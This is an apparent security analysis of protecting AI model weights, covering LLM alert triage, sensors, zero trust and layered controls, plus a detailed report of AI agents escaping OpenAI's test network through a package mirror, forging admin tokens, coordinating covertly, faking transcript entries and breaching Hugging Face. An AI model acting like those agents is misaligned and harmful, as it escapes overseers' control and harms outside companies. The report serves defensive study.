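Asking the model to review its own answer made its decisions worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then split the work among several agents. One proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The result is promising but needs repeating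 elsewhere, because the team tested the system on the same alerts they had used to find failures and guide its design. All but five of the attack alerts also came from website scans, which are very different from file theft.

A second detection method is less useful as a check when it makes the same errors as the first. All five original methods missed the same 26 of the 225 alerts, compared with about nine if their misses had been independent. This is unsurprising, since they all used the same model. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared five different models and found that they often reported harmless activity as attacks, but that their errors overlapped little. Checking a result with a different model may therefore work better than using another prompt with the same model.

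In Canale's simulation, letting Google's Gemini 4 close alerts cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but the model also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. An attacker can make this more likely by writing a plausible excuse, such as a repair ticket number, into a field that the model will read. Telling the model to treat those fields only as data did not solve the problem, because it can still use a false excuse as evidence that the activity is harmless.

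Fixed rules on what the model may decide worked better. In Canale's recommended design, alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts, and the model may close other alerts only if it reports at least 90% confidence. Under these rules, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and missed none of the 127 attacks that the earlier stages had found. It missed four in a later set of simulations.

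The weaker part of the design was the detection stage before the language model, which sorts alerts and cannot recover an attack that never caused one. That stage found 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but only 17% of attacks of new types. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems found the test intruders only once within the limit on false alarms.

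### Sensors on a training cluster

AI clusters make some of these problems harder because researchers constantly write and build new programs, so a program that nobody has run before is a weak sign of an attack. In Canale's simulation, detection of new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5% when staff installed 300 new harmless ones a day. A classifier that examined the files themselves restored most of the lost detection. But one such classifier flagged 29.9% of harmless files built with tools absent from its training data, compared with 0.09% of those built with familiar tools. A cluster full of custom software could produce many such false alarms.

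The sensor also takes processor time. Vendors usually quote a small average, but an average is a poor guide for training, where machines often have to wait for the slowest one to finish each step. If a sensor has a 0.1% chance of briefly delaying any one machine during a step, the chance that it delays at least one of 1,000 machines is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. At the earlier assumption of $2 per accelerator-hour, a 1% slowdown on a cluster of 8,000 accelerators costs about $1.4 million a year. That is small compared with the value of the weights, but developers should measure the delay on their own jobs before they accept a vendor's figure.

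Isolating a machine is more disruptive. If one job uses the whole cluster and saves a checkpoint every hour, cutting off one machine loses half an hour of work on average. Restarting takes another 15 minutes, so each isolation costs 8,000 × 0.75 × $2 = $12,000. That is clearly worth paying once to stop a theft. But if isolation were automatic, the ten false alerts a day that remain with two independent signals would cause the cluster to lose 7.5 hours a day. For most alerts, a better first response is to block the machine's connections outside the cluster and revoke its access to storage that the job isn't using, while the job continues. Full isolation can wait for a person's decision or a very reliable alert.

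Short-lived containers may disappear before an analyst can isolate them. If a container runs for 30 seconds and an analyst opens the alert ten minutes later, its files and memory are gone. A sensor on the host machine can cover all the containers there and send their records out immediately, though it cannot follow a computation inside an accelerator. The developer can also set the cluster to copy a suspicious container before deleting it. On services where the cloud provider runs the host, customers often cannot install a host sensor and must rely on the provider's logs or on a sensor inside each container.

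A program with enough privilege to watch and stop everything on a machine can also crash it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Windows sensor. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. A new detection rule had tried to read a 21st input value when the sensor supplied only 20. Because the sensor ran inside the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand.

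The faulty file did not affect Linux, which most AI clusters run. But Red Hat had warned the month before that CrowdStrike's sensor could crash some Red Hat Linux servers.

CrowdStrike had released the update to customers everywhere at once, and afterwards promised to release such files in stages. If it had started with 1% of the machines and noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 would have failed. An AI developer can similarly update ten machines in a cluster of 1,000 and wait a few hours before updating the rest. The remaining machines lack the newest detection rules during that time, but the delay is usually worth it to avoid a simultaneous crash.

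The service that controls the sensors needs as much protection as the weights. Many EDR products let administrators run commands on any machine with a sensor, so an intruder who takes over that service could read checkpoints through it. Developers should require a second person to approve those commands on machines that hold weights. In an enclave like the one the SL5 draft proposes, the control service would also have to run inside the isolated network, because the sensors could not reach a vendor's cloud.

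## How do the four controls depend on one another?

Each control relies on the others for information or for the ability to act. A detection tool needs login records and storage logs to recognise a theft, and the identity system and the network to stop it. In the hypothetical intrusion below, a developer running all four controls loses 3% of a checkpoint, but loses much more if any one control is missing.

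### A theft at two in the morning

At 02:00, an intruder copies a session token from a researcher's laptop and uses it on another machine. The researcher's account is allowed to read one 1 TB checkpoint. Training machines are allowed to send data to only one outside service, a file store that the developer shares with a partner. A network device limits that traffic to 100 Mbit/s. The intruder also has an account on the file store.

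| Time | Intruder | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Submits a training job with the stolen session | The identity system accepts the session and records an unfamiliar machine |
| 02:05 | Starts a copying program inside the job | The sensor reports a program that the researcher's jobs have never run |
| 02:06 | Starts reading the checkpoint at 10 Gbit/s | The storage service allows the read |
| 02:20 | Finishes reading and starts sending | The storage service logs a 1 TB read, and the detection tool raises an alert |
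| 03:00 | Has sent 30 GB | An analyst ends the session, stops the job and blocks the connection |

The tool combines three signals into a risk score, using the formula that Canale tested. If each signal has a weight of 0.4, two of them give a score of 0.64 and all three give 0.78. The tool raises an alert at 0.7, so it needs all three signals, which are the login record, the sensor's report and the storage log. The analyst also needs them to identify which session to end and which job to stop.

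Suppose staff also review the night's reads of weight files at 09:00. The next table shows what happens if the developer lacks one of the controls.

| Missing control | What happens | Data lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | The analyst acts at 03:00 | 30 GB |
| Identity management (all researchers share one account) | Logins come from many machines at all hours, so the score stops at 0.64 and the morning review shows nothing odd | 1 TB, by 00:33 the next night |
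| Storage log | The score stops at 0.64, and the morning review has no entry to find | 1 TB, by 00:33 the next night |
| Network limits | The alert still comes at 02:20, but the file leaves at 10 Gbit/s | 1 TB, by 02:33 |
| Detection and response | A reviewer notices the read at 09:00 and calls the researcher | 300 GB |

Different assumptions would give different numbers. For example, a rule that raised an alert for every unfamiliar machine would work without the storage log, but it would also raise one whenever someone got a new laptop. But shared accounts and missing logs are dangerous partly because the detection tool keeps running and shows no alerts, so nobody notices the damage they do.

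### Using the evidence before granting access

The identity system recorded the unfamiliar machine at 02:00 and accepted the session anyway. In a zero-trust architecture, that evidence would have affected the decision. The basic rule is that nobody gets access just for being inside the organisation's network. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST publication, divide the work among three components. For the stolen session, they would work like this:

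1. The job requests the checkpoint. A policy enforcement point, here a gateway in front of the weights store, holds the request and forwards it for a decision.
2. The policy engine combines the requester's identity and permissions with the state of the device, the rules for that checkpoint, the account's past behaviour and reports of current threats.
3. The engine grants or denies access and logs the decision.
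4. The policy administrator, which is a program despite its name, tells the gateway to open the connection or keep it closed.
5. The gateway monitors an open connection. New logs and alerts go back to the engine, which can withdraw its approval.

NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide to building such systems from commercial products, calls for this assessment to continue in real time until access ends. The gateway can then cut off a transfer in progress, whereas a storage service that checks a token only at the start would let it finish.

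The engine can evaluate each request alone or compare it with the account's recent history. If it evaluates the 02:00 request alone, the request passes, because the session is valid and the researcher is allowed to read the file. An engine that uses history can demand stronger proof of identity when a request is unusual. Rose and colleagues give the example of an accountant who normally works office hours but opens the financial system in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar place. In the 02:00 case, asking the intruder for the researcher's security key would stop the theft before the read began, without involving an analyst.

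An intruder who controls the researcher's laptop can avoid most of this by using it during office hours, because the machine is familiar and may pass its health checks. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that someone with valid credentials and a device owned by the organisation may still be able to read anything the account is allowed to read.

The design also makes access depend on more systems. If the laptop's sensor stops reporting, the engine has to either refuse the researcher or decide without current data on the device's state. Refusing is safer for the weights, but then a fault in the sensor service can stop research. Rose and colleagues also expect the engine to refuse some legitimate requests during a period of adjustment.

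### The race to stop the transfer

If the engine grants access, defenders have to act before the file is gone. Let D be the time from the start of the intrusion to the alert, R the time from the alert to an effective response, and P the time the intruder needs to take the file and send it out. Defenders stop the theft if

`D + R < P`

This approach is called time-based security, after Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998). In an article for Cyber Defense Magazine, Schwartau applies it to a jewellery shop. If the window offers no resistance and the alarm and the police together take 121 seconds, robbers who need two minutes get away. Stronger glass would help by increasing P.

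In the hypothetical intrusion, P is the 20 minutes needed to take the checkpoint plus the 22 hours and 13 minutes needed to send it. The table compares different speed limits and responses.

| Speed limit and response | D | R | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s, analyst on call | 20 min | 40 min | 22 h 33 min | Stopped with 3% sent |
| 10 Gbit/s, analyst on call | 20 min | 40 min | 33 min | Lost 27 minutes before the analyst acts |
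| 10 Gbit/s, automatic block | 20 min | 1 min | 33 min | Stopped with 7.5% sent |
| 100 Mbit/s, alert on Saturday, staff return on Monday at 09:00 | 20 min | 54 h 40 min | 22 h 33 min | Lost early on Sunday |

The lower speed limit makes P about 40 times as long, but this makes no difference in the bottom row because nobody reads the alert in time. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) gives a real example from outside computing. In February 2014, a co-pilot hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight and told ground control himself, so detection took almost no effort. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss escort because the Swiss Air Force did not start work until 8 a.m.

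Staff can also open an alert without responding to it. At OpenAI, staff investigated an alert about their agents on 27 June 2026 but let the run continue, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

Delaying an intruder helps responders only after they have been alerted. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on physical security, therefore counts only the delay that barriers cause after defenders first detect the intruder. Limits on outgoing traffic do well by this measure because an intruder meets them last, after the other controls have had several chances to detect the theft.

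Public data on how often defenders detect an attack before data leaves are poor. Farhang and Grossklags found 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database, but only 150 entries gave an exact time to discovery, which averaged 198 days. Only five entries gave an exact time for the data to leave, ranging from two days to two months. Four of these also had a definite discovery time, and in all four the data left first. Because the database consists of publicly disclosed breaches, it probably leaves out many attacks that defenders stopped in time.

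CrowdStrike (2026), which sells detection and response services, found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first compromised system to another one. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began taking data out within four minutes of first gaining access (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*). An analyst who takes 40 minutes to respond may therefore have to remove the intruder from several machines.

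Automatic blocking is faster, and pausing one outgoing transfer for an hour usually costs little if the alert was false.

### When do layers multiply?

Suppose a developer has three barriers against theft: the access decision, the network rules, and detection with a response. The log counts as part of detection. If each barrier fails against 10% of attacks, any one of them is enough to stop a theft, and they fail independently, then an attack succeeds with probability

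`0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001`

or 0.1%. But the controls in the 02:00 intrusion did not work like this. The access check and the list of destinations both let the theft through, and the speed limit and the alert could stop it only together. If all three barriers have to work, the chance of a successful theft is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

Independence is just as important. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for several failures with one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading work on modeling them. In *The Beta Factor Method*, a worked example from the software vendor ReliaSoft, the estimated chance that a pair of redundant disks will fail within a year rises from 0.03% to 0.16% when the calculation includes shared causes.

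Now suppose that one administrator account controls all three barriers and that intruders take it over in 1% of attacks. The probability of a successful theft becomes

`0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011`

or 1.1%, eleven times as high as before. Halving each barrier's own failure rate to 5% would reduce this only to 1.01%. Halving the chance of a takeover would reduce it to 0.6%, so the developer should work on the shared account first.

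The 1% is a guess. Some security specialists object to using probabilities for deliberate attacks at all, because an intruder looks for the shared account, whereas disks fail by chance. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that defenders are still uncertain about when and how an attack will come. They do not expect accurate predictions, but they think rough probabilities can show which of two designs is better. The comparison above holds as long as takeovers happen in clearly more than 0.1% of attacks.

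Controls can also fail together without sharing an account, because the same attacks are hard for both. Littlewood and Strigini write the chance that detectors A and B both miss an attack as

`Q_A × Q_B + covariance`

where Q_A and Q_B are their average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the two tend to miss the same attacks and negative if one tends to catch what the other misses. Suppose half of all attacks use malware and half use stolen logins. Detector A misses 2% of the malware attacks and 38% of the login attacks, an average of 20%. The table compares three partners for it, each of which also misses 20% on average. It assumes that misses are independent within each type of attack.

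| Detector B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 2% of malware attacks, 38% of login attacks | 7.2% |
| 20% of each | 4% |
| 38% of malware attacks, 2% of login attacks | 0.8% |

A developer that already has a strong malware detector should therefore choose its next detector for how well it catches stolen logins, even if another product has a better overall score. The product that missed every identity and cloud step in the MITRE test would need to be paired with such a detector.

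### Taking the shared account apart

If one administrator account controls everything, an intruder who takes it over could let training machines connect to any outside address, turn off the logging of reads, and set the detection tool to ignore one machine. Each change would look like ordinary administration. exida's *Cybersecurity Risks to Automated Safeguards*, a paper on industrial plants, lists shared credentials among the weaknesses that let one intrusion defeat several layers of protection.

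Zero trust can make this worse by concentrating decisions in one engine. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can configure the engine could make unapproved changes, and that a compromised policy administrator could allow access to resources that should be off limits. They recommend logging and auditing every configuration change. But these records protect the weights only if the people and programs that change the rules cannot also change the log.

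After the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI called for prevention, detection and mitigation controls that are independent of one another. One step is to give the network, the log store and the detection tool separate administrator accounts. Separate accounts under the same identity provider are not enough, because an intruder who controls the provider can log in as any of them. At least the log store should have its own logins, with hardware keys that administrators register directly with the log store.

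Suppose that each barrier in the calculation above now has its own account, and that intruders take over each account in 1% of attacks, independently of the others. Each barrier then fails in 10.9% of attacks, and all three fail together in 0.13%, compared with 1.1% when they shared an account. This improvement disappears if one engineer uses all three accounts from the same laptop, so different people should hold them. A laboratory with only three infrastructure engineers may not be able to separate the accounts fully, but it can still require a second person's approval to delete logs or turn off alerts.

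Enforcement also has to happen where the workload cannot interfere with it, which is why a separate network device applied the speed limit in the 02:00 intrusion. Rose and colleagues similarly recommend that the policy engine communicate with the gateways over a network that ordinary machines cannot reach directly.

The detection tool has to end sessions and block connections in other systems, so it could not respond if it were completely separated from them. Developers can reduce the risk from a compromised tool by allowing it to cut off access but not grant it, and by disabling its remote commands on machines that hold weights. An intruder who took over the tool could then still stop a training run or hide alerts, but could not use it to grant access to a checkpoint.

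## How did agents leave OpenAI's research network, and what did its monitoring report?

The agents left OpenAI's research network through a shared package service that they had permission to use. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July 2026. Staff let the test continue after the first alert and repaired the service after the second. They began stopping the test only after the third, eight days after the agents started taking secrets from Hugging Face. Most of this account comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, and outsiders have checked only parts of it.

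The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In each task, the model has to capture a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, to measure their full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent carried out most of the intrusion, while the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

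### The intended design

Each agent worked in its own container, with a command shell, Python and sometimes a browser. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, so an agent that took over its container would not automatically gain an internet connection.

OpenAI ran a package mirror so that agents could install software. The mirror used JFrog's Artifactory, which could fetch packages from the public internet. Some workloads could also read web pages through a second service with centrally enforced rules. The design was meant to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic, connections to forbidden destinations, and network activity that staff could not trace to a particular model.

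### One credential for many workloads

Many research workloads shared, by design, an Artifactory credential that let them write files as well as download packages. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. The shared credential already permitted this. Sharing it also weakened the tracing that the design was supposed to provide.

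On 26 June, agents used the shared credential and a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens to obtain an administrator token. They used that token to create persistent administrator accounts.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but on 8 July agents found a way to write to the rebuilt service without one. They wrote their messages as folder names. The service also issued them anonymous tokens valid for a year, though their attempts to use these to gain administrator access failed.

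They regained that access on 13 July by stealing Artifactory's signing key. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the key in a part of the service that anyone could read, and used it to forge a new administrator token. Artifactory accepted the token because OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft and the key still worked.

### The permitted route out

On 9 July, an agent that had gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got Artifactory to make the connection. In the graph of allowed connections described earlier, the sandbox had no arrow to the internet, but it had one to Artifactory, which had one to the internet.

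Agents had first used this route on 26 May. After the July repair, three early attempts to use Artifactory to reach outside addresses failed. Less than two days after the repair, agents got through again using flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. The repair had blocked the known flaws, but agents that were good at finding new ones could still reach Artifactory, a complicated program with its own internet connection.

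If staff had filled the package store in advance and blocked it from connecting to the outside, the agents would not have had this path out. Researchers would have had to wait for any package the store lacked, but that delay seems reasonable for a test of hacking ability.

### Signals missed and signals misjudged

The table separates events that OpenAI's staff apparently did not notice from those that they noticed but did not fully act on.

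| Date | Event | Response | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First message between agents | None reported | Missed |
| Late May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet | An internal team noticed both, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board | Seen, but not passed on |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory | None reported that day | Missed |
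| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue | Seen and misjudged |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity overloads Artifactory, followed by an alert | Staff found the administrator-level compromise, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July | Seen and partly understood |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None reported | Missed |
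| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and steal Artifactory's signing key | None reported | Missed |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual identity-related requests | Staff investigated and stopped the runs | Seen and acted on |

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend. The responders had found agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network, and neither was part of the hacking test. The port sweep they also found might have meant only that the test was working. By 5 July, two groups of staff had seen the message board, but those handling the outage still did not understand its importance. Their rebuild erased the board as a side effect.

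The delay in May may also have affected the model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training the persistent model on 11 June, about two weeks after the internal team had noticed the problem, and that the message board and the route to the internet were available during training. OpenAI found that agents in training sometimes received rewards after probing their surroundings in unauthorised ways, and that this behaviour increased during one of the runs that produced the model.

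The times in OpenAI's timeline, all in UTC, give these intervals:

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First message, 12 May | Port-sweep alert, 27 June | 46 days |
| Port-sweep alert | Staff open a security incident, 5 July | 8 days |
| Rebuilt service goes online, 6 July, 01:16 | Agents reach the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | 46 hours 50 minutes |
| Agents reach the internet | Identity alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
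| First secrets taken from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | Identity alert | 8 days 7 hours |
| Identity alert | Staff begin stopping the runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

During the eleven and a half days without an alert, the agents were very active in Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran itself. The part of Artifactory that held the main message board eventually contained about 20 million files and folders, including roughly 1.2 million messages or pieces of files that agents had shared. An alarm that compared the number of new entries with the service's usual volume would probably have gone off.

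### From the third alert to Hugging Face

The response on 19 July was much better than the one on 27 June, but the agents kept moving through the network while staff investigated. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they read 956 secrets from a central store, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. By 16:00 they controlled the machine running Artifactory's container, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account, which lasted about eight hours. They also gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster and set up public entry points that may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet.

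OpenAI's monitoring never reported that the company's agents had attacked another company. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the intruder had taken them, and it had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

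Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages, and shut down six pods. OpenAI then temporarily blocked all outgoing traffic from these research workloads, removed Artifactory from their environment and began rebuilding the compromised cluster.

Finding every running copy of the models took longer. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the persistent model's family, but on 29 July they found another copy still running, with little traffic. A developer that wants to stop a model quickly needs a complete list of where it runs.

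### The outside review and the critics

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they thought the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flags properly.

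OpenAI's scorer did no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had developed a way to make a session's record show one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such false entries. All the false entries they found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Its statement may refer to different records, but it is hard to reconcile with these findings.

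The reviewers worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts and free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not pay them. They relied heavily on Sol to read the material, although it was one of the two models involved. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes Greenblatt half-jokingly calling the work a "slop-vestigation". The reviewers found mistakes in Sol's output and could not rule out that it had misled them.

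The review covered an agreed period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. It did not cover the earlier behaviour in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the safeguards, or OpenAI's investigation and repairs, so the account of who saw which alert, and why staff let the run continue, comes from OpenAI alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations in which outsiders can run the models involved and examine their training data.

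In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams says OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add monitoring to catch the next attempt, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI took other steps on 5 and 6 July, including removing the credential and restricting requests to Artifactory. But its account of those two days mentions no new monitoring, and the silence that followed supports Williams's main point.

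Critics also question how openly OpenAI has reported such events. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) says that researchers who investigated the takeover believe OpenAI knew of it by June. If they are right, OpenAI had another warning before the July attack. The senator's office also asks when the company learned that its agents may have used other sites to coordinate, and why it did not disclose these incidents. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

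### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced changes to each of the controls that had failed. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached web service for specific tasks. Two layers now isolate their network traffic, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Further controls are meant to prevent a workload from changing its own boundary. Code from high-risk models must run inside a virtual machine, which isolates it from the host more strongly than a container does.

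OpenAI is setting up a common baseline of monitoring in all its research environments, covering identity, networks and the control plane. It is also adding sensors on host machines and tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program has a reason to touch. Tripwires suit this problem well because an agent that uses a fake administrator password has clearly left its task, while a port sweep can be part of a hacking test. Automated probes will regularly test whether the controls still work.

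The change most relevant to 27 June is a rule for pausing activity. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, following this rule would have led to a pause by 13:03 even if staff had taken the full hour. The agents read the 956 secrets an hour and 40 minutes after that.

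Had the rule been in force on 27 June, it would have stopped the run only if staff had treated the alert as real. They correctly identified its cause but thought it was harmless. Someone could make the same mistake in a hacking test by calling attack-like behaviour a false positive. OpenAI is therefore also writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary. It is working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

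### Would the present monitoring have caught it?

Much of OpenAI's new monitoring examines a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most internal coding this way, but not the tests in which the incident happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the monitoring in place by late August would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach.

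In October, OpenAI supported the claim with a replay of the recorded behaviour. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI describes a system with four stages:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They pass on whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest.
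2. A second model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent can read the whole history and run code in a sandbox of its own.
4. For sensitive workloads, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person.

The random sample is a sensible precaution against behaviour that the classifiers do not recognise. If they miss 50 separate acts of misconduct by an agent, and the system samples each one independently, there is still a 92% chance that at least one reaches the second stage (1 − 0.95^50). The fourth stage also helps with false entries in transcripts, because a different system writes the network logs.

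The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI ran it itself, and nobody has published an independent check. While investigating the incident, the company had also used hindsight to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so a good result on the same incident is less useful for predicting how they would perform on another.

The timing is also unclear. An alert a little over 30 hours before the first secrets left Hugging Face would have come late on 9 July. By then, agents had been able to reach the internet for almost two days, and that morning they had run code in a customer's workload at Modal, a cloud company. That doesn't fit OpenAI's statement that the warning would have let staff step in well before the models could reach outside services. If OpenAI dates the escape from the first internet access on 8 July, the alert would have come about 76 hours before the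 breach, and "more than 30 hours" would be an oddly low figure to give.

Monitoring of this kind also depends on models writing down what they intend. The agents in July were very open about their cheating, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI says it designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. Blumenthal's letter says the company has acknowledged that its newer model, Astra, is harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring.

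The present system would probably have raised an alert before the breach. It is less certain that staff would have stopped the agents, since on 27 June they had correctly traced an alert to the agents and let them continue.

### Have the changes held?

In September, a model in a training run reached the live internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This detection is better evidence than the replay, because nobody knew in advance that there was an incident to find. Detection was much faster than in July, when it took eleven and a half days, but the isolation had failed again. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

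Later that month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments for training and testing. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the boundaries, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Finding all three kinds of gap so soon after a major rebuild suggests that more remain. РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that outside analysts from METR and Redwood also discovered several weaknesses during a three-week test of OpenAI's safety systems.

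Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the August review, expected this. She told Axios that relying on better sandboxes alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. OpenAI has some evidence that changing what agents try to do can help. In its own tests after the incident, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

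According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI had similarly concluded by November that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models, so it now monitors all internal model use that involves tools.

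## How did one stolen secret open Hugging Face's clusters?

One stolen secret opened several of Hugging Face's clusters because it held 136 keys, including an administrator credential that those clusters shared. Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called secrets and grants permission to read each secret as a whole, so a program that needs one key in a secret can read all of them. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* gives the figure of 136 and also lists a key to the company's private network in the secret.

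Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July 2026 in its *Security incident disclosure*, before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 27 July it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The timeline and OpenAI's report agree on the main route but differ on how far the agents got.

### From a dataset to the clusters

Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets on workers, which ran in pods on a production cluster. On 11 July, agents that had left OpenAI's research network uploaded datasets that exploited two flaws in this process. One flaw let a dataset make a worker return files from its own disk, including credentials. Hugging Face checked the remote addresses in a dataset's settings against an approved list, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the check did not cover local files. The other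 flaw let text in the settings run as code on the worker.

The agents uploaded the datasets using Hugging Face users' tokens they had found exposed online. Revoking those tokens sooner would have helped the users but probably would not have stopped the attack, since anyone can open an account and upload a dataset.

OpenAI reports that the agents had administrative or host-level access to more than one cluster less than 13 hours after they first ran code on a worker. The table lists the main steps and a measure that would have stopped or limited each one. A privileged pod has administrator-level access to the machine it runs on. Admission control is a check that Kubernetes makes before it accepts a new pod.

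| What the agents did | Identity or segmentation measure |
|---|---|
| Made a worker return its own credentials | Keep credentials out of the program that opens outsiders' data |
| Ran code on workers | Process each dataset in a disposable sandbox that cannot connect to the control plane |
| Took the cloud credentials of the machine under a worker | Block pods from the service that issues those credentials |
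| Started a privileged pod and took over the machine | Refuse such pods through admission control |
| Read the secret with 136 keys | Give each workload its own secret, containing only the keys it needs |
| Joined the private network with a stolen key | Issue keys that work once, for one registered device |
| Used the shared administrator credential | Give each cluster a separate credential with narrow permissions |
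| Forged tokens with a stolen signing key | Keep the signing key in a hardware security module |

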